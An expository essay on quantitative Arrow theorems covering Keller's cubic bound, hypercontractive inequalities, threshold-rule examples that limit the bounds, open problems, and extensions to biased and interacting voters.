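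Cycles are much rarer than that. One kind occurs when every voter prefers a to b, at least one prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Society then ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. Of the three rankings that put a above b, only c > a > b also puts c above a. If everyone prefers a to b, each voter therefore holds that ranking with probability 1/3, and the chance that more than half of them do is 5.6 per cent with 21 voters and 0.027 per cent with 101. In the other kind of cycle, which is equally likely, everyone prefers c to b and a majority prefers a to c.

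The distance is therefore about 18 times P(F) with 21 voters and about 3,700 times P(F) with 101 voters. The ratio grows without limit because the distance falls like 0.5ⁿ and P(F) is at most 0.471ⁿ, so no constant K can satisfy D(F,G) ≤ K × P(F) for every rule.

Keller showed that a linear bound fails even when the distance is much larger than 2⁻ⁿ, which is close to the smallest it can be. His example replaces unanimity with a quota, so that a overtakes b when at least a fixed share of the voters, more than half, prefer a to b. With a quota just above one half, the distance shrinks at an exponential rate as close to zero as we like, but P(F) still becomes a vanishing fraction of the distance as the electorate grows.

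### The cubic theorem

Keller then asked whether δ could be a constant times ε². For distance to the always-transitive class the answer is no, and the correct power is essentially the cube. Keller's theorem is:

> There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every k ≥ 3, every n and every ε > 0, if F is an independent rule on k alternatives with P(F) ≤ C(ε/k²)³, then some G in the always-transitive class satisfies D(F,G) ≤ ε.

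In other words, the distance is at most a constant times k² times the cube root of P(F). The factor k² comes from Mossel's extension of the result from three alternatives to k. The constant C is extremely small because Keller uses Mossel's theorem for every rule that is not very close to the class.

For the remaining rules, the proof uses an exact formula for P(F) with two positive terms and one negative term. It bounds each term in the required direction, without using Gaussian variables.

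### Counting cycles two functions at a time

Keller writes 1 for + and 0 for −, so a cycle occurs when f, g and h are all 1 or all 0. The formula is

> P(F) = Pr[f = 1, g = 1] + Pr[g = 0, h = 0] − Pr[f = 1, h = 0].

Keller derives it from Kalai's formula, but we can check it by counting. The event f = g = 1 contains the cycle (1, 1, 1) and the non-cyclic outcome (1, 1, 0). The event g = h = 0 contains the cycle (0, 0, 0) and the non-cyclic outcome (1, 0, 0). The two non-cyclic outcomes make up the event f = 1, h = 0, which the last term subtracts.

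Every term here is the probability of an event, unlike the Fourier terms in Kalai's formula, so Borell's reverse inequality bounds the two positive terms from below. The remaining step is to show that the subtracted probability is not too large.

### The Bonami–Beckner inequality

The upper bound comes from the ordinary hypercontractive inequality, which Aline Bonami proved in 1970 and William Beckner proved independently in 1975. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, states it for two functions. If x and y have correlation ρ ≥ 0, and r and s are positive numbers with ρ ≤ √(rs) ≤ 1, then

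> E[u(x)v(y)] ≤ E[|u(x)|^(1+r)]^(1/(1+r)) × E[|v(y)|^(1+s)]^(1/(1+s)).

As with the reverse inequality, let u and v indicate two events, with probabilities p and q, and reverse the signs in y so that the correlation becomes 1/3. Choosing r = s = 1/3 then gives the bound

> Pr[both events occur] ≤ (pq)^0.75.

With r = 1/9 and s = 1, the bound is p^0.9 × q^0.5, which is better when p is much smaller than q.

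The exponent 0.75 has a short proof. Let T smooth a function by multiplying each Fourier coefficient at level s by (1/√3)ˢ. For a single vote, T turns u = α + βx into α + βx/√3. The average of (Tu)⁴ is α⁴ + 2α²β² + β⁴/9, which is at most (α² + β²)², the square of the average of u². O'Donnell explains how to extend such an inequality from one voter to n voters by induction.

Now let u be the function that indicates an event of probability p, and let M be the average of (Tu)². This equals the average of u × T(Tu), since both are the same sum of Fourier coefficients. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, that average is at most p^0.75 times the fourth root of the average of (T(Tu))⁴. The fourth root is at most √M, by the inequality for T. So M ≤ p^0.75 × √M, which means that √M ≤ p^0.75. Smoothing both u and v has the same effect as a correlation of 1/3 between their inputs,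 so the probability that both events occur is the average of Tu × Tv. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most (pq)^0.75. ∎

The two inequalities bound the probability that both events occur. If each event has a probability of 1 per cent, the joint probability is between 0.0001 and 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent if the events were independent. This range is wide, and the proof works only because the positive terms usually involve at least one event that is not rare.

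### When one alternative is almost always last

A simplified version of one of Keller's cases shows how the exponents compare. Suppose a is nearly always last, so f is nearly always 0 and h is nearly always 1. Let p be the probability that f = 1 and q the probability that h = 0, with p ≤ q. Suppose also that at least half the time society prefers c to b, so that g = 0. Replacing f by 0 and h by 1 gives a rule that always puts a last, so F is within p + q ≤ 2q of the always-transitive class.

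The subtracted term, Pr[f = 1, h = 0], is at most (pq)^0.75, and hence at most q^1.5. For the term Pr[g = 0, h = 0] we need the reverse inequality for events of different sizes, which Mossel and colleagues also proved. If the events have probabilities 2⁻ᵃ and 2⁻ᵇ, and the correlation is −1/3, then both occur with probability at least 2 to the power

> −(9/8)(a + b + ⅔√(ab)).

When a = b, the exponent is −3a, which gives the familiar cube. When one event has probability one half, a is 1, and for large b the exponent is close to −(9/8)b. So Pr[g = 0, h = 0] is at least roughly q^(9/8), which is much larger than q^1.5 for small q.

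For example, let q = 10⁻⁶. The lower bound on Pr[g = 0, h = 0] is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ and the subtracted term is at most 10⁻⁹, so P(F) is at least 7 × 10⁻⁹, while the distance is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. The relation between P(F) and the distance is much closer to linear than to cubic, though it is not linear.

### The cube near a fixed ranking

The bound becomes weaker if g is also nearly constant. Suppose that g is nearly always 1, so that society nearly always returns b > c > a. It can depart from this ranking by reversing one or more of the three pairs. If it reverses only b and c, or only c and a, the outcome is still a ranking, because those alternatives are next to each other. A cycle occurs in exactly two situations:

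- Society reverses b and a, the top and bottom alternatives, and neither of the other pairs.
- Society reverses both neighbouring pairs but keeps b above a.

Reversing only the top and bottom alternatives creates a cycle. If this reversal has probability p, and every other reversal has probability at most p, then by the Bonami–Beckner inequality another reversal accompanies it with probability at most 2p^1.5. P(F) is therefore at least p − 2p^1.5, which is nearly linear in p.

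A society can avoid these cycles by never reversing the top and bottom alternatives. Then a cycle requires both of the other reversals, g = 0 and h = 0, to happen on the same profile. If each has probability at least m, the reverse inequality guarantees only that both happen with probability at least m³, which is the source of the cube in Keller's theorem.

In general all three reversals may occur, with very different probabilities. Keller goes through the possibilities, choosing between the bounds (pq)^0.75 and p^0.9 × q^0.5. In every case that needs these inequalities, the subtracted probabilities cancel at most half of the positive ones. The result for three alternatives is that, if at least one pair function is close enough to a constant and D is the distance from F to the always-transitive class, then

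> P(F) ≥ (D/2)³/10.

### Splitting the rule by a near-dictator

If the nearest rule in the class is a dictatorship, none of the pair functions is close to a constant, so this bound does not apply directly. As in Mossel's proof, Keller fixes the ranking of the near-dictator, say voter 1, which gives one rule for the other voters for each of the six possible rankings. Each of these rules agrees with a fixed ranking except with probability at most 6D, so its pair functions are close to constants.

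At least one of the six rules must be at distance more than D/4 from the class. Otherwise, we could replace every conditional pair function within D/4 of a constant by that constant. The resulting rule would never cycle and would be within 3D/4 of F, which contradicts D being the smallest possible distance. We apply the cubic bound to a rule at distance more than D/4 and multiply by 1/6, the probability of voter 1's ranking, to get P(F) ≥ (D/8)³/60.

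This is enough for Keller's theorem, but the upper bound on joint events gives a much stronger result near a dictator. Each pair of alternatives has two conditional probabilities that society disagrees with voter 1, one for each way voter 1 can rank the pair. Let p be the largest of these six probabilities, and suppose that it is the probability that society ranks b above a when voter 1 prefers a to b.

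Now let voter 1 have the ranking a > c > b. If society ranks b above a but follows voter 1 on the other two pairs, the outcome is a cycle. The first departure has probability p, and the departures on the other pairs each have probability at most p. By the Bonami–Beckner inequality, each of these coincides with the first departure with probability at most p^1.5. Since voter 1 has this ranking with probability 1/6,

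> P(F) ≥ (p − 2p^1.5)/6.

Each pair function differs from the dictator with probability at most p, so the distance to the dictatorship is at most 3p. If the distance is at most 1/32, then p is at most 1/16, because voter 1 prefers a to b half the time. Then 2p^1.5 is at most p/2, and P(F) is at least p/12. The distance is therefore at most 36P(F) for any F within 1/32 of a dictatorship, balanced or not. By the easy converse of the quantitative theorem, the distance is also at least P(F), so the two are of the same order in this range.

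Dictatorships and fixed rankings behave differently because a dictator's ranking varies between profiles. For any pair of alternatives, the dictator ranks the two first and last on a third of profiles, and reversing only that pair on such a profile creates a cycle. A fixed ranking always has the same neighbouring pairs, and society can reverse one of them at a time without creating a cycle.

### A society that attains the cube

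To show that the cubic bound is nearly the best possible, Keller uses a rule close to a fixed ranking. The function f is always 0, and g and h are threshold functions that return 1 with probability 1 − ε.

This society's default ranking is b > c > a. It always ranks b above a, even if every voter disagrees. The voters can move c above b only with an unusually large majority, and they need a majority of the same size to move a above c. In an electorate of 10,000, for example, a quota of about 51.2 per cent makes each change happen on 1 per cent of profiles. Either change alone gives a transitive ranking, c > b > a for the first and b > a > c for the second, so a cycle requires both.

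When ε is small, the distance from this rule to the always-transitive class is exactly ε. Ignoring the votes on either of the contested pairs changes the rule by ε and puts it in the class, and every other way of preventing cycles requires a larger change.

This is the situation of the two opposed quotas from the discussion of Borell's inequality, where the joint probability was roughly ε³.

Let s be the margin that the quota requires, divided by √n. In a large electorate with a small ε, the chance of reaching one quota is about e^(−s²/2)/(2.5s). An estimate by Mossel and colleagues bounds the chance of reaching both quotas by a constant times e^(−3s²/2)/s². The cube of the first expression has the same exponential but s³ in the denominator, so P(F) is at most a constant times s × ε³. Since s is about √(2 ln(1/ε)), the factor multiplying ε³ in this bound is of order √(log(1/ε)).

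Keller states the factor as log(1/ε), which is correct as an upper bound but larger than necessary. Integrating the Gaussian distribution numerically gives these values for a large electorate:

| Distance ε | P(F) | P(F)/ε³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 |
| 1 per cent | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 |
| one in a million | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6.0 |

So no theorem of this kind can have a δ larger than ε³√log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. This rules out ε² and any other power of ε with an exponent below 3.

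The large electorate matters. If c overtakes b only when all voters prefer c to b, and a overtakes c only when all prefer a to c, the rule produces a cycle on exactly one profile, in which everyone has the ranking a > c > b. The distance is then 2⁻ⁿ, and P(F) = 6⁻ⁿ, the smallest positive value possible with n voters. P(F) is therefore the distance raised to the power log₂ 6, or about 2.58, which makes it larger, relative to the cube of the distance, than it is for a large electorate with a quota just above one half.

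### The distance for a single pair

In the cubic example, society's ranking of a and b does not depend on the votes. Someone who cares about Arrow's original conditions might already find this rule unacceptable, however far it is from the always-transitive class. Keller therefore also measures a weaker kind of closeness with a second distance, D₂(F). It is the smallest distance, over all pairs of alternatives, from the pair function to the nearest constant or dictator. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they differ.

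D₂(F) is small as soon as a single pair has a nearly fixed order or a near-dictator, whatever happens on the other pairs. It is never larger than the distance from F to the always-transitive class. For any three alternatives, a rule in the class has a constant or dictatorial function on at least two of the three pairs they form. In the cubic example it is zero. Keller's theorem for this distance is:

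> There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every number of alternatives k ≥ 3, every n and every small ε > 0, every independent rule F with P(F) ≤ C × ε^β satisfies D₂(F) ≤ ε. The exponent is β = (9/8)(1 + 1/(3√log₂(1/ε)))².

The exponent β tends slowly to 9/8 as ε tends to zero. It is about 1.30 when ε is 10⁻⁶ and still about 1.17 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound does not depend on the number of alternatives, because finding one suitable pair among any three alternatives is enough.

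The exponent is the same as in the case where a is almost always last, for the same reason. If the pair function closest to a constant returns its rarer value with probability ε, another event of probability at least one half would always combine with this one to make a cycle. We then apply the reverse inequality to one rare event and one common event, rather than two rare ones.

Keller's example for this theorem is the society with quotas that ruled out a linear bound. It ranks b above a unless a large majority prefers a to b, and b above c unless a large majority prefers c to b. Each of these large majorities occurs with probability ε. It ranks a and c by majority vote. A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a requires a to reach its quota against b but lose the majority vote to c.

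If a just reaches its quota, with a margin of s on the scale used before, the margin for c over a is centred on −s/3 and has variance 8/9. The chance that this margin is positive, as it must be for c to win, is roughly exp(−s²/16). Since ε, the chance that a reaches its quota, is roughly exp(−s²/2), the chance for c is about ε^(1/8), and the product of the two is about ε^(9/8). When ε is one in a million, P(F) is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ in a large electorate, more than ten billion times its value in the cubic example at the same ε.

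Keller describes this theorem too as tight up to a logarithmic factor, but the example matches it less closely than that. Both have the limiting exponent 9/8, but β approaches this limit from above, which makes the lower bound smaller by a factor of about

> 2^(0.75√log₂(1/ε)).

This factor is about 10 when ε is one in a million, and as ε shrinks it eventually exceeds any power of log(1/ε). It arises because the general form of the reverse inequality has a cross term, ⅔√(ab), even when one of the events has probability one half. A majority vote in a large electorate avoids most of that loss.

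The theorem also limits how rare cycles can be when no pair's ranking is fixed in advance or dictated by one voter. If no pair function is a constant or a dictator, each differs from every such function on at least one of its 2ⁿ inputs, so D₂(F) is at least 2⁻ⁿ. P(F) is then at least of order 0.458ⁿ, apart from factors that change more slowly than exponentially. In a large electorate, such a rule cannot confine its cycles to a single profile. The rule that uses unanimity and majority voting, with its bound of 0.471ⁿ, comes close to this limit, and Keller conjectured that no other rule satisfying Arrow's conditions has a lower probability of a cycle.

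## What the constants guarantee and what remains undetermined

The cube in Keller's theorem is nearly optimal, but the theorem also contains a constant, and that constant decides what it guarantees in practice. For three alternatives, Keller proves that the distance is at most ε whenever

> P(F) ≤ min(C, ε³/50,000).

The cubic term alone would be useful. At a distance of 1 per cent it is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, but C is far smaller.

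### How small C is

Keller's cubic argument covers only rules within 2^−500,003 of the always-transitive class. For all other rules he applies Mossel's theorem at that distance, which gives

> C = exp(−C′ × 2^10,500,063),

where C′ is the constant in Mossel's theorem, whose value nobody has worked out. The power of two has more than three million digits. Unless C′ is itself absurdly small, C is the smaller term in the minimum for every distance of practical size.

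For most electorates, the cubic argument also covers no rule outside the always-transitive class. Two different pair functions disagree on at least one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so any such rule is at distance at least 2⁻ⁿ from the class. With 500,003 voters or fewer, that distance is too large for the argument to apply.

The figure of 500,000 arises because the exponent β approaches 9/8 very slowly. In one case, Keller has to bring β down to 1.12606 to get below a competing exponent of 1.12706, and this requires events with probabilities below about 2^−500,000. A more careful treatment could probably extend the range a great deal, but the constant would remain tiny, because even if the cubic argument covered every distance up to 1 per cent, Mossel's theorem would still contribute exp(−C′ × 10⁴²) at that distance.

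### One per cent with a hundred voters

The following table shows how small P(F) must be to guarantee that a rule on three alternatives with 100 voters is within 1 per cent of the always-transitive class.

| Result | Rules covered | P(F) below |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem alone | all independent rules | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |
| Mossel, bound that depends on n | all independent rules | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Mossel, bound that does not depend on n | all independent rules | exp(−C′ × 10⁴²) |
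| Keller | all independent rules | exp(−C′ × 2^10,500,063) |
| Kalai | balanced rules | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first figure is 6⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability of a single profile. The second is ε³/(36n³) with ε = 0.001, because Mossel bounds the distance by 10ε. The shorter version of his proof given earlier raises the second figure to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Kalai did not specify his constant, so the last figure uses the bound of 45P(F) derived above.

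At this distance, the theorem with the best dependence on ε gives the weakest guarantee. Keller notes in a footnote that the bound with n⁻³ can be stronger when n is "relatively small". If C′ is near 1, "relatively small" includes any electorate that could exist. With eight billion voters, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is far larger than either bound that does not depend on n.

The true threshold may be much higher. In a large electorate, Keller's cubic example is at distance 1 per cent and has a paradox probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, so no bound for that distance that holds for every n can exceed this probability. No known result rules out a bound close to it. The uncertainty is small by comparison for balanced rules, where the largest possible ratio of distance to paradox probability lies between 3 and about 4.5 when cycles are rare.

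### A proof without the invariance principle

Keller lists as a main open problem finding a direct proof for rules whose pair functions are far from constant. Such a proof would avoid the invariance principle and lead to a "decent" constant. An explicit lower bound on P(F) at some moderate distance would be enough if the cubic argument also held at that distance. The problem still seems to be open. When Filmus reviewed related work in May 2026, he cited only the results of Kalai, Mossel and Keller for Arrow's theorem with rare cycles. *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* (2025) uses more general methods to prove theorems of this type for many consistency conditions, but for the condition that two verdicts are never both "yes", its δ is again exponentially small in a power of 1/ε.

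*Noise stability on the Boolean hypercube via a renormalized Brownian motion* (Eldan, Mikulincer and Raghavendra, 2022) makes progress on the step that causes the exponential loss, giving a new proof of Majority Is Stablest. In the proof, each vote starts at 0 and moves randomly until it reaches + or −, slowing down as it approaches either end. The proof tracks the expected value of f as the votes move. The average of the square of this expected value at a fixed time is the noise correlation of f with itself, which is bounded by comparing the process with the corresponding one for a Gaussian threshold function.

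Eldan and colleagues prove a bound whose error is a constant times κ^(2/81) when every influence is at most κ and the correlation is 1/3. The error in earlier proofs shrinks only like 1/log(1/κ), apart from a smaller factor. But the new bound is for a single function, and Mossel's argument requires one for two different functions, one of which may have influential voters. Eldan and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to such generalizations.

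If it did extend, with the same exponent, δ would become a very high power of ε, where Mossel expected a power of ε. His argument needs an error of order ε¹⁸, so the influence cutoff η would be of order ε⁷²⁹ and the bound η³/36 of order ε²¹⁸⁷. Ignoring constants, this is 10⁻⁴³⁷⁴ for ε = 0.01, and Arrow's theorem alone gives a stronger bound when there are fewer than about 5,600 voters. A better invariance principle could therefore make this method's bound a power of ε but still leave it too small to be useful.

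### The logarithmic gap

For three alternatives and small ε, the best possible δ lies between constant multiples of ε³ and ε³√log(1/ε). The cubic example gives the upper bound. Another rule with one fixed pair could remove the logarithm from this bound only if it used two rare events that coincide even less often than two opposed quotas do.

Majority Is Stablest rules this out if every voter's influence is tiny compared with ε, because quotas are then optimal up to a negligible error. That leaves rules in which some voters have noticeable influence. The obvious candidate, a rule that requires m particular voters to be unanimous, is worse, because its P(F) exceeds ε³ by a factor that is a power of 1/ε. Proving that no two events beat opposed quotas by more than a constant factor would close the gap for rules with one fixed pair.

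### The factor k²

With k alternatives, Keller's theorem requires P(F) to be below a constant times ε³/k⁶. Mossel expected that the dependence on k could be removed.

Combining many copies of the cubic example rules that out. Divide the alternatives into m groups of three, rank the groups in a fixed order, and use a copy of the example to rank the alternatives within each group. A random ranking of all the alternatives gives independent rankings within the groups, so the copies' outcomes are independent. Any rule in the always-transitive class differs from each copy with probability at least ε₀, the distance of a single copy, so the combined rule's distance from the class is at least 1 − (1 − ε₀)ᵐ. Its paradox probability is at most m times that of one copy.

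With 100 groups and ε₀ = 1 per cent, the rule's distance from the class is at least 63 per cent, yet in a large electorate it produces a cycle on at most 0.035 per cent of profiles. With a million groups and ε₀ = one in a million, the distance is still at least 63 per cent, but P(F) is at most 6 × 10⁻¹². So no δ that depends on ε alone can work for every k.

For the total distance to equal a small ε, each copy must have a distance of about ε/m, so P(F) is about m(ε/m)³ = ε³/m², up to the logarithmic factor. The best δ must therefore shrink at least about as fast as 1/k², and Keller's theorem shows that it need not shrink faster than 1/k⁶. To narrow this range, a proof would have to use the probability of a cycle anywhere in the outcome instead of treating each triple separately.

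### Are threshold functions optimal for every n?

The examples that limit Keller's bounds all use threshold functions. Keller conjectures that, among all rules where f, g and h return + with three given probabilities, those with threshold functions produce the fewest cycles, both in the limit and for every large enough n.

To see how this relates to Majority Is Stablest, suppose that one odd function f decides all three pairs. If we reverse every sign in one of the two inputs, their correlation changes from −1/3 to 1/3 and the noise correlation changes sign. Kalai's formula becomes

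> P(F) = ¼ − ¾S(f),

where S(f) is the noise correlation of f with itself at correlation 1/3, called its noise stability. Minimizing cycles is the same as maximizing S(f), so the conjecture would make majority exactly the most stable function for a given n. Majority Is Stablest allows a small error, which disappears only in the limit. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) calls the theorem's name "a slight misnomer" for this reason.

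As printed, the conjecture is false because it has no condition on influence. A dictatorship is balanced, like majority, but never produces a cycle. The conjecture would still be false if it excluded dictators. With five voters, majority produces a cycle with probability 5/72, or 6.9 per cent. If three of the five decide by majority and society ignores the other two, the probability is 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. The conjecture therefore needs a condition that excludes small committees, such as Kalai's requirement of symmetry between voters. Keller presumably had such a condition in mind, since he describes the conjecture as including Majority Is Stablest.

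Even with that repair, there is reason for caution. Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026), in *When Majority Fails*, studied two other conjectures in which majority was supposed to be exactly optimal for every odd n:

- Among balanced weighted majorities, the ordinary majority has the lowest noise stability.
- If an observer sees each vote with a fixed probability below one half and has to guess the result, majority is the easiest balanced function to guess.

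Both conjectures are true for three voters and false for every odd number of voters from five up. The same counterexample refutes both, and it differs from majority on only two opposite inputs. With five voters, it is a weighted vote in which two voters have two votes each and the other three have one. Ivanisvili and Xie had already found this counterexample to the second conjecture with the help of a large language model.

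The second conjecture is the more worrying precedent. It holds in the limit for functions with small influences, as Kamath and colleagues note, but the exact version fails for every odd n above three. Still, neither result refutes Keller's conjecture. The weighted vote is less stable than majority, so it produces more cycles, and the probability of a cycle is 23/324, or 7.1 per cent.

### The smallest possible paradox probability

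A rule that can fix the order of one pair of alternatives can confine its cycles to a single profile. Keller asked how rare cycles can be under Arrow's conditions, which do not allow a rule to fix a pair's order. He compared this to a question about families of sets in which every two sets overlap. The Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem identifies the largest such families, and the Hilton–Milner theorem finds the largest among the rest. Similarly, dictatorships are known to be the best rules for avoiding cycles, and Keller wanted to know how well the next best rules do.

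Rules very close to a dictator produce cycles with probability of order 2⁻ⁿ, and so do rules whose three pair functions are all nearly constant. Keller's earlier rule, which requires unanimity to rank a or c above b and uses majority for a against c, does better. Let q be the probability that more than half of n voters prefer c to a when each does so independently with probability 1/3. For odd n,

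> P(F) = 2 × 2⁻ⁿ × q − 3⁻ⁿ,

which is at most 0.471ⁿ. With 21 voters it is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A rule that follows voter 1 unless the other 20 all disagree has a paradox probability of about 10⁻⁶.

For rules with no constant or dictatorial pair function, Keller's lower bound is of order 0.458ⁿ. This order omits a factor of about 2^(−0.75√n), which is less than 0.01 for 101 voters.

A simpler estimate closes the gap between the two rates. Suppose f returns + on at least one input x, and h returns + on at least half of its inputs. The input x has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Given x, each voter's sign on c against a agrees with that voter's sign in x with probability 1/3. The probability that h returns + is lowest if h does so only on the least likely half of its inputs. For odd n, these are the inputs that agree with x for more than half of the voters, and their total probability given x is q. So f and h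 both return + with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ × q.

Keller's proof uses Borell's inequality to get a lower bound for such a pair of events, where one may be very rare and the other has probability at least one half. If we use 2⁻ⁿ × q instead, the rest of the proof shows that P(F) is at least a constant times (√2/3)ⁿ/√n for large enough n. Since √2/3 is about 0.4714, the example has the optimal rate, and 0.458 is too low. The n required is again astronomical, because the proof still relies on C for rules whose pair functions are all far from constants and dictators.

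Keller conjectured that the example is exactly optimal, which is a harder question. He also asked whether the version with quotas is optimal among non-dictatorial rules at distance at least ε from every rule that cannot produce all six rankings. The answer to this second question, as worded, is no. The rule that follows voter 1 unless everyone else disagrees is not a dictatorship and is far from every rule that omits a ranking. Its paradox probability tends to zero as n grows, while the quota rule's stays near a fixed value for each ε. The question is therefore interesting only for rules that are also far from every dictatorship.

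## Voters who are not uniform or not independent

Real voters do not choose their rankings at random, and they influence one another, so Guilbaud's 8.8 per cent does not estimate how often actual majorities cycle. The theorem addresses a narrower question, whether an independent rule can confine its cycles to a negligible share of all profiles without being nearly dictatorial or nearly fixing an alternative's place. The answer does not depend on how real voters behave, because the uniform distribution is used here only to count profiles.

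The objection is stronger if real electorates rarely produce the profiles that lead to cycles. To answer it, we need versions of the theorem for other distributions, but these cannot cover every distribution. For example, majority voting never cycles if all voters always share one ranking.

### Independent voters with unequal rankings

Mossel extended his theorem to independent voters who draw their rankings from a symmetric distribution, in which each ranking is as likely as its reverse. Let α be the probability of the least likely ranking. With three alternatives, α is at most 1/6, its value for uniform voters.

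Under a symmetric distribution, each voter still prefers a to b with probability one half, so influences and the Poincaré inequality stay the same. The correlation between a voter's signs on two pairs does change. Let r be the probability of a > b > c, which is also the probability of c > b > a. The calculation for uniform voters then gives a correlation of 2r − (1 − 2r) = 4r − 1 between a against b and b against c. Keller showed that Kalai's formula still holds if we replace −1/3 with the appropriate correlation in each of the three sums. Since every ranking has probability at least α, no correlation exceeds 1 − 4α in absolute value.

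For example, suppose the alternatives lie on a left-right political spectrum, with b in the centre. Suppose also that 40 per cent of voters have the ranking a > b > c, 40 per cent have the reverse, and 5 per cent have each of the other four rankings. The correlations are then 0.6, −0.8 and −0.8, and in a large electorate majority voting produces a cycle on 5.7 per cent of profiles.

Other fair rules also produce cycles here. If one odd function decides all three pairs and has weight W on level one, the generalized formula gives P(F) ≥ 0.048(1 − W). For rules that treat voters symmetrically in Kalai's sense, W is at most about 2/π in a large electorate, so P(F) is at least about 1.7 per cent. Keller proved that every symmetric distribution with α > 0 has such a lower bound, independent of the number of voters.

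The theorem can fail if α = 0. Suppose that nobody ranks a in the middle and the other four rankings are equally likely. Each voter then puts a above both b and c or below both, so the majority does too and never produces a cycle. Yet majority voting is far from every dictator, and no alternative is always first or always last.

### How the exponents change

With correlations of size at most 1 − 4α, the exponent in Borell's inequality becomes 2/(4α) = 1/(2α). If two different voters have influence at least ε on two different pairs, both are pivotal with probability at least ε^(1/(2α)). Any particular rankings of those two voters have probability at least α², so

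> P(F) ≥ α² ε^(1/(2α)).

The proof of the Gaussian Arrow theorem applies Borell's inequality a second time, with a correlation of at most √(1 − 4α). This contributes another factor of at most 1/α to the exponent.

| | Uniform voters, α = 1/6 | Left–right example, α = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible size of a correlation, 1 − 4α | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Exponent for two influential voters, 1/(2α) | 3 | 10 |
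| Exponent in the Gaussian theorem, 1/(2α²) | 18 | 200 |
| Power of 1/ε in Mossel's δ, 3 + 1/(2α²) | 21 | 203 |

For the simpler theorem that depends on n, we replace ε with the cutoff ε/n. The argument then shows that F is within 10ε of the always-transitive class if ε < α²/9 and

> P(F) < α² (ε/n)^(1/(2α)).

Mossel's paper states this bound in two other forms, both incorrect. The introduction gives α² ε^(−1/(2α)) n⁻³, which exceeds 1 when ε is small enough and would then imply that every independent rule is close to the class.

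The later section on symmetric distributions gives the bound as α² ε³ n^(−1/(2α)), which is false when α is below 1/8. A counterexample is the earlier rule that always ranks b above a, and departs from b > c > a only if all voters prefer c to b or all prefer a to c. Its distance from the class is 2⁻ⁿ, and it cycles only if everyone has the ranking a > c > b. If that ranking has probability α = 0.05 and there are 100 voters, the probability of a cycle, P(F), is about 10⁻¹³⁰. The printed bound is about 10⁻¹¹⁶ when ε is just below a tenth of the distance, so it would imply that the rule is closer to the class than it is.

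The proof of the theorem that does not depend on n is harder when a correlation is positive, as in the left–right example. Among functions with small influences, threshold functions then maximize the noise correlation instead of minimizing it, so the threshold rule F* no longer minimizes every term of Kalai's formula. Mossel instead constructs a Gaussian counterpart for each pair function separately. When influences are small, these counterparts have nearly the same noise correlations as the original functions, whatever the signs of the correlations, and the Gaussian Arrow theorem applies to them.

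Keller's cubic proof does not carry over to all symmetric distributions. Keller explains that for highly biased ones, Borell's lower bound is too weak to exceed the Bonami–Beckner upper bound. For example, when one alternative is almost always last and both bounds use a correlation of size ρ, the positive term is at least roughly q^(1/(1−ρ²)) and the subtracted term is at most q^(2/(1+ρ)), where q is a small probability. These bounds guarantee that the positive term is larger only if ρ < 1/2. With ρ = 1 − 4α, this requires α > 1/8, which excludes the left–right example.

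### Every ranking possible

Without symmetry, one alternative of a pair may be more popular than the other. Mossel's treatment of small influences still works, but his argument for two influential voters requires a reverse hypercontractive inequality for biased votes, which he did not have in 2009. Mossel, Oleszkiewicz and Sen proved one in *On reverse hypercontractivity* (2011).

Suppose that every combination of a voter's signs on two pairs is at least κ times as likely as it would be if the signs were independent, for some κ > 0. If an event about the first pair and an event about the second each have probability at least ε, then both occur with probability at least ε raised to the power

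> (2 − √(1 − κ))/(1 − √(1 − κ)).

The condition means that we can generate the second sign by drawing it independently of the first with probability κ, and otherwise letting it depend on the first. Because of these independent draws, the two events must sometimes occur together. For uniform voters, the combination (+, +) has probability 1/6 instead of the 1/4 that independent signs would give, so κ = 2/3. The exponent is then about 3.37, slightly worse than Borell's 3.

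Koehler and Mossel report that repeating Mossel's proof with this inequality gives a quantitative Arrow theorem for independent voters with any full-support distribution, which gives every ranking a positive probability. δ depends on the distribution but not on the number of voters.

The distance between rules also depends on the distribution of voters' rankings, so a rule can be close to a fixed ranking partly because of the electorate. Suppose that a > b > c has probability 20 per cent and the other five rankings have 16 per cent each. Each voter then prefers a to b, b to c, and a to c with probability 52 per cent each. With 10,001 voters, majority voting returns a > b > c on all but about one profile in 10,000. Cycles are rare, and majority voting is close to a fixed ranking, as the theorem requires. The same rule would return another ranking if opinion shifted.

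### Voters drawn towards agreement

To study voters who influence one another, Koehler and Mossel use a model that the physicists Raffaelli and Marsili had introduced. For two voters i and j, let d(i,j) be the number of pairs of alternatives that they rank in opposite orders. With three alternatives, this is 0 for identical rankings and 3 for reversed ones. The probability of a profile is proportional to

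> exp(−(β/n) Σ d(i,j)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of voters. The parameter β ≥ 0 measures the pull towards agreement. At β = 0 we have uniform independent voters. For larger β, profiles with less disagreement become more likely, although each voter considered alone is still equally likely to have any ranking.

One way to produce such profiles is to pick a voter at random, redraw that voter's ranking with a slight bias towards the average opinion of the others, and repeat this many times. Physicists call this a mean-field model because each voter interacts equally with all the others.

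For three alternatives, the behaviour changes at β = 3/4:

- If β < 3/4, a quantitative Arrow theorem holds. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, depending on ε and β but not on n, such that any independent rule with paradox probability below δ is within ε of the always-transitive class. The model's distribution determines both the paradox probability and the distance.
- If β > 3/4, majority voting produces a cycle with probability at most 2exp(−cn), where c > 0 depends on β.

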